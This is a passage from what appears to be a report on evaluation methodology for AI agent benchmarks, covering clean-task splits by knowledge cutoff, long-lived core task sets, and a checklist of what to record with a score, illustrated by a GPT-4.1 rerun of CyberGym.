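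Abdelnabi and colleagues cite fuzzing competitions as a model for refreshed benchmarks. These competitions, whose entrants search for bugs the way OSS-Fuzz does, already hold a new round every few months. A new round can show which competitor is best, but if all the targets are new, it can't show how much the whole field has improved, which is what the core is meant to measure.

A simpler version of the hybrid uses dates. Szolnoki and Antal (2026) ask users of *JavaVulBench*, their benchmark for finding flaws in Java code, to report one score for all the tasks and another for the "clean" tasks, which date from after the model's knowledge cutoff. On a sample of 200 pieces of code, GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.488 on all tasks and 0.528 on the clean ones, which gives no sign that it benefited from remembering older flaws. Szolnoki and Antal suspect that the older flaws were harder.

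Each model has a different set of clean tasks, because a task is clean only if its code is newer than the model's training cutoff. In the audited test set, 12% of the 12,139 pieces of code predate GPT-4o's cutoff and 59% predate Claude Sonnet 4's, so the two models' clean scores come from partly different tasks. A fairer comparison would use only code that is new to both models, but that group shrinks as models with later cutoffs are added.

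The core also has to be large enough to show a modest yearly improvement, and 50 tasks would usually be too few. Since it has to last for years, builders should include tasks that the best current models can't solve.

### What to record with a score

Zhu and colleagues checked how ten agent benchmarks report their results. Only MLE-bench had a plan for regular updates, and it was also the only one to give any measure of statistical significance.

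There is still little official guidance on agent tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft, argues that testers should make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices that left agent evaluations out of scope. It noted that many of the practices still apply to agent evaluations and referred readers to AI 800-2 for the rest.

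In May 2026, Inspect Evals reran GPT-4.1 on its copy of CyberGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and published a useful record of the test. The table lists the minimum a tester should record and what Inspect Evals reported.

| Item | What to record | The CyberGym rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | version number, exact tasks and any local repairs | 2-A, all 1,507 tasks at level 1 |
| Environment digests | the digest of each container image | not given |
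| Harness | name, version, tools and internet access | Inspect, no internet, some security tools installed |
| Limits | turns, tokens, time, money and number of attempts | 202 messages |
| Model identifier | full dated name, reasoning effort and safeguards | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Knowledge cutoff | the date, and who stated it | not given |
| Run date | when the agent ran, not when the score came out | May 2026 |
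| Conditions for retesting | the events that would make the score out of date | not given, though earlier results are marked invalid |

GPT-4.1 solved 11.6% of the tasks, compared with 9.4% in the original paper. The difference is about two standard errors, so it may not be chance. A reader can use the record to look for other causes. The 202 messages were meant to match the paper's 100 rounds, but Inspect Evals let some tasks return longer outputs, and its agent couldn't download software as the original agent could. Without these details, someone might take the higher score as evidence that OpenAI had improved the model.

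Testing software can save much of this automatically. UK AISI's Inspect lets testers set limits on messages, tokens, time and cost, and writes the task's version into the log. The environment digests matter for the pinning described earlier, and the limits matter for any series that depends on keeping them constant, as AISI's does with its token cap.

Testers rarely state conditions for retesting, although doing so is easy. A tester could promise to rerun the model if the benchmark's comparability number changes, if someone finds a fault in the grader, or if the developer changes the model or its default harness. Setting a date for retesting is also useful, because vulnerabilities and attacks change without any announcement. For a security team choosing an agent, retesting after six months might be reasonable. If the developer has retired the model by then, the tester should mark the score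 as final. Later versions of the benchmark can then be linked to that score only through other models or shared tasks.
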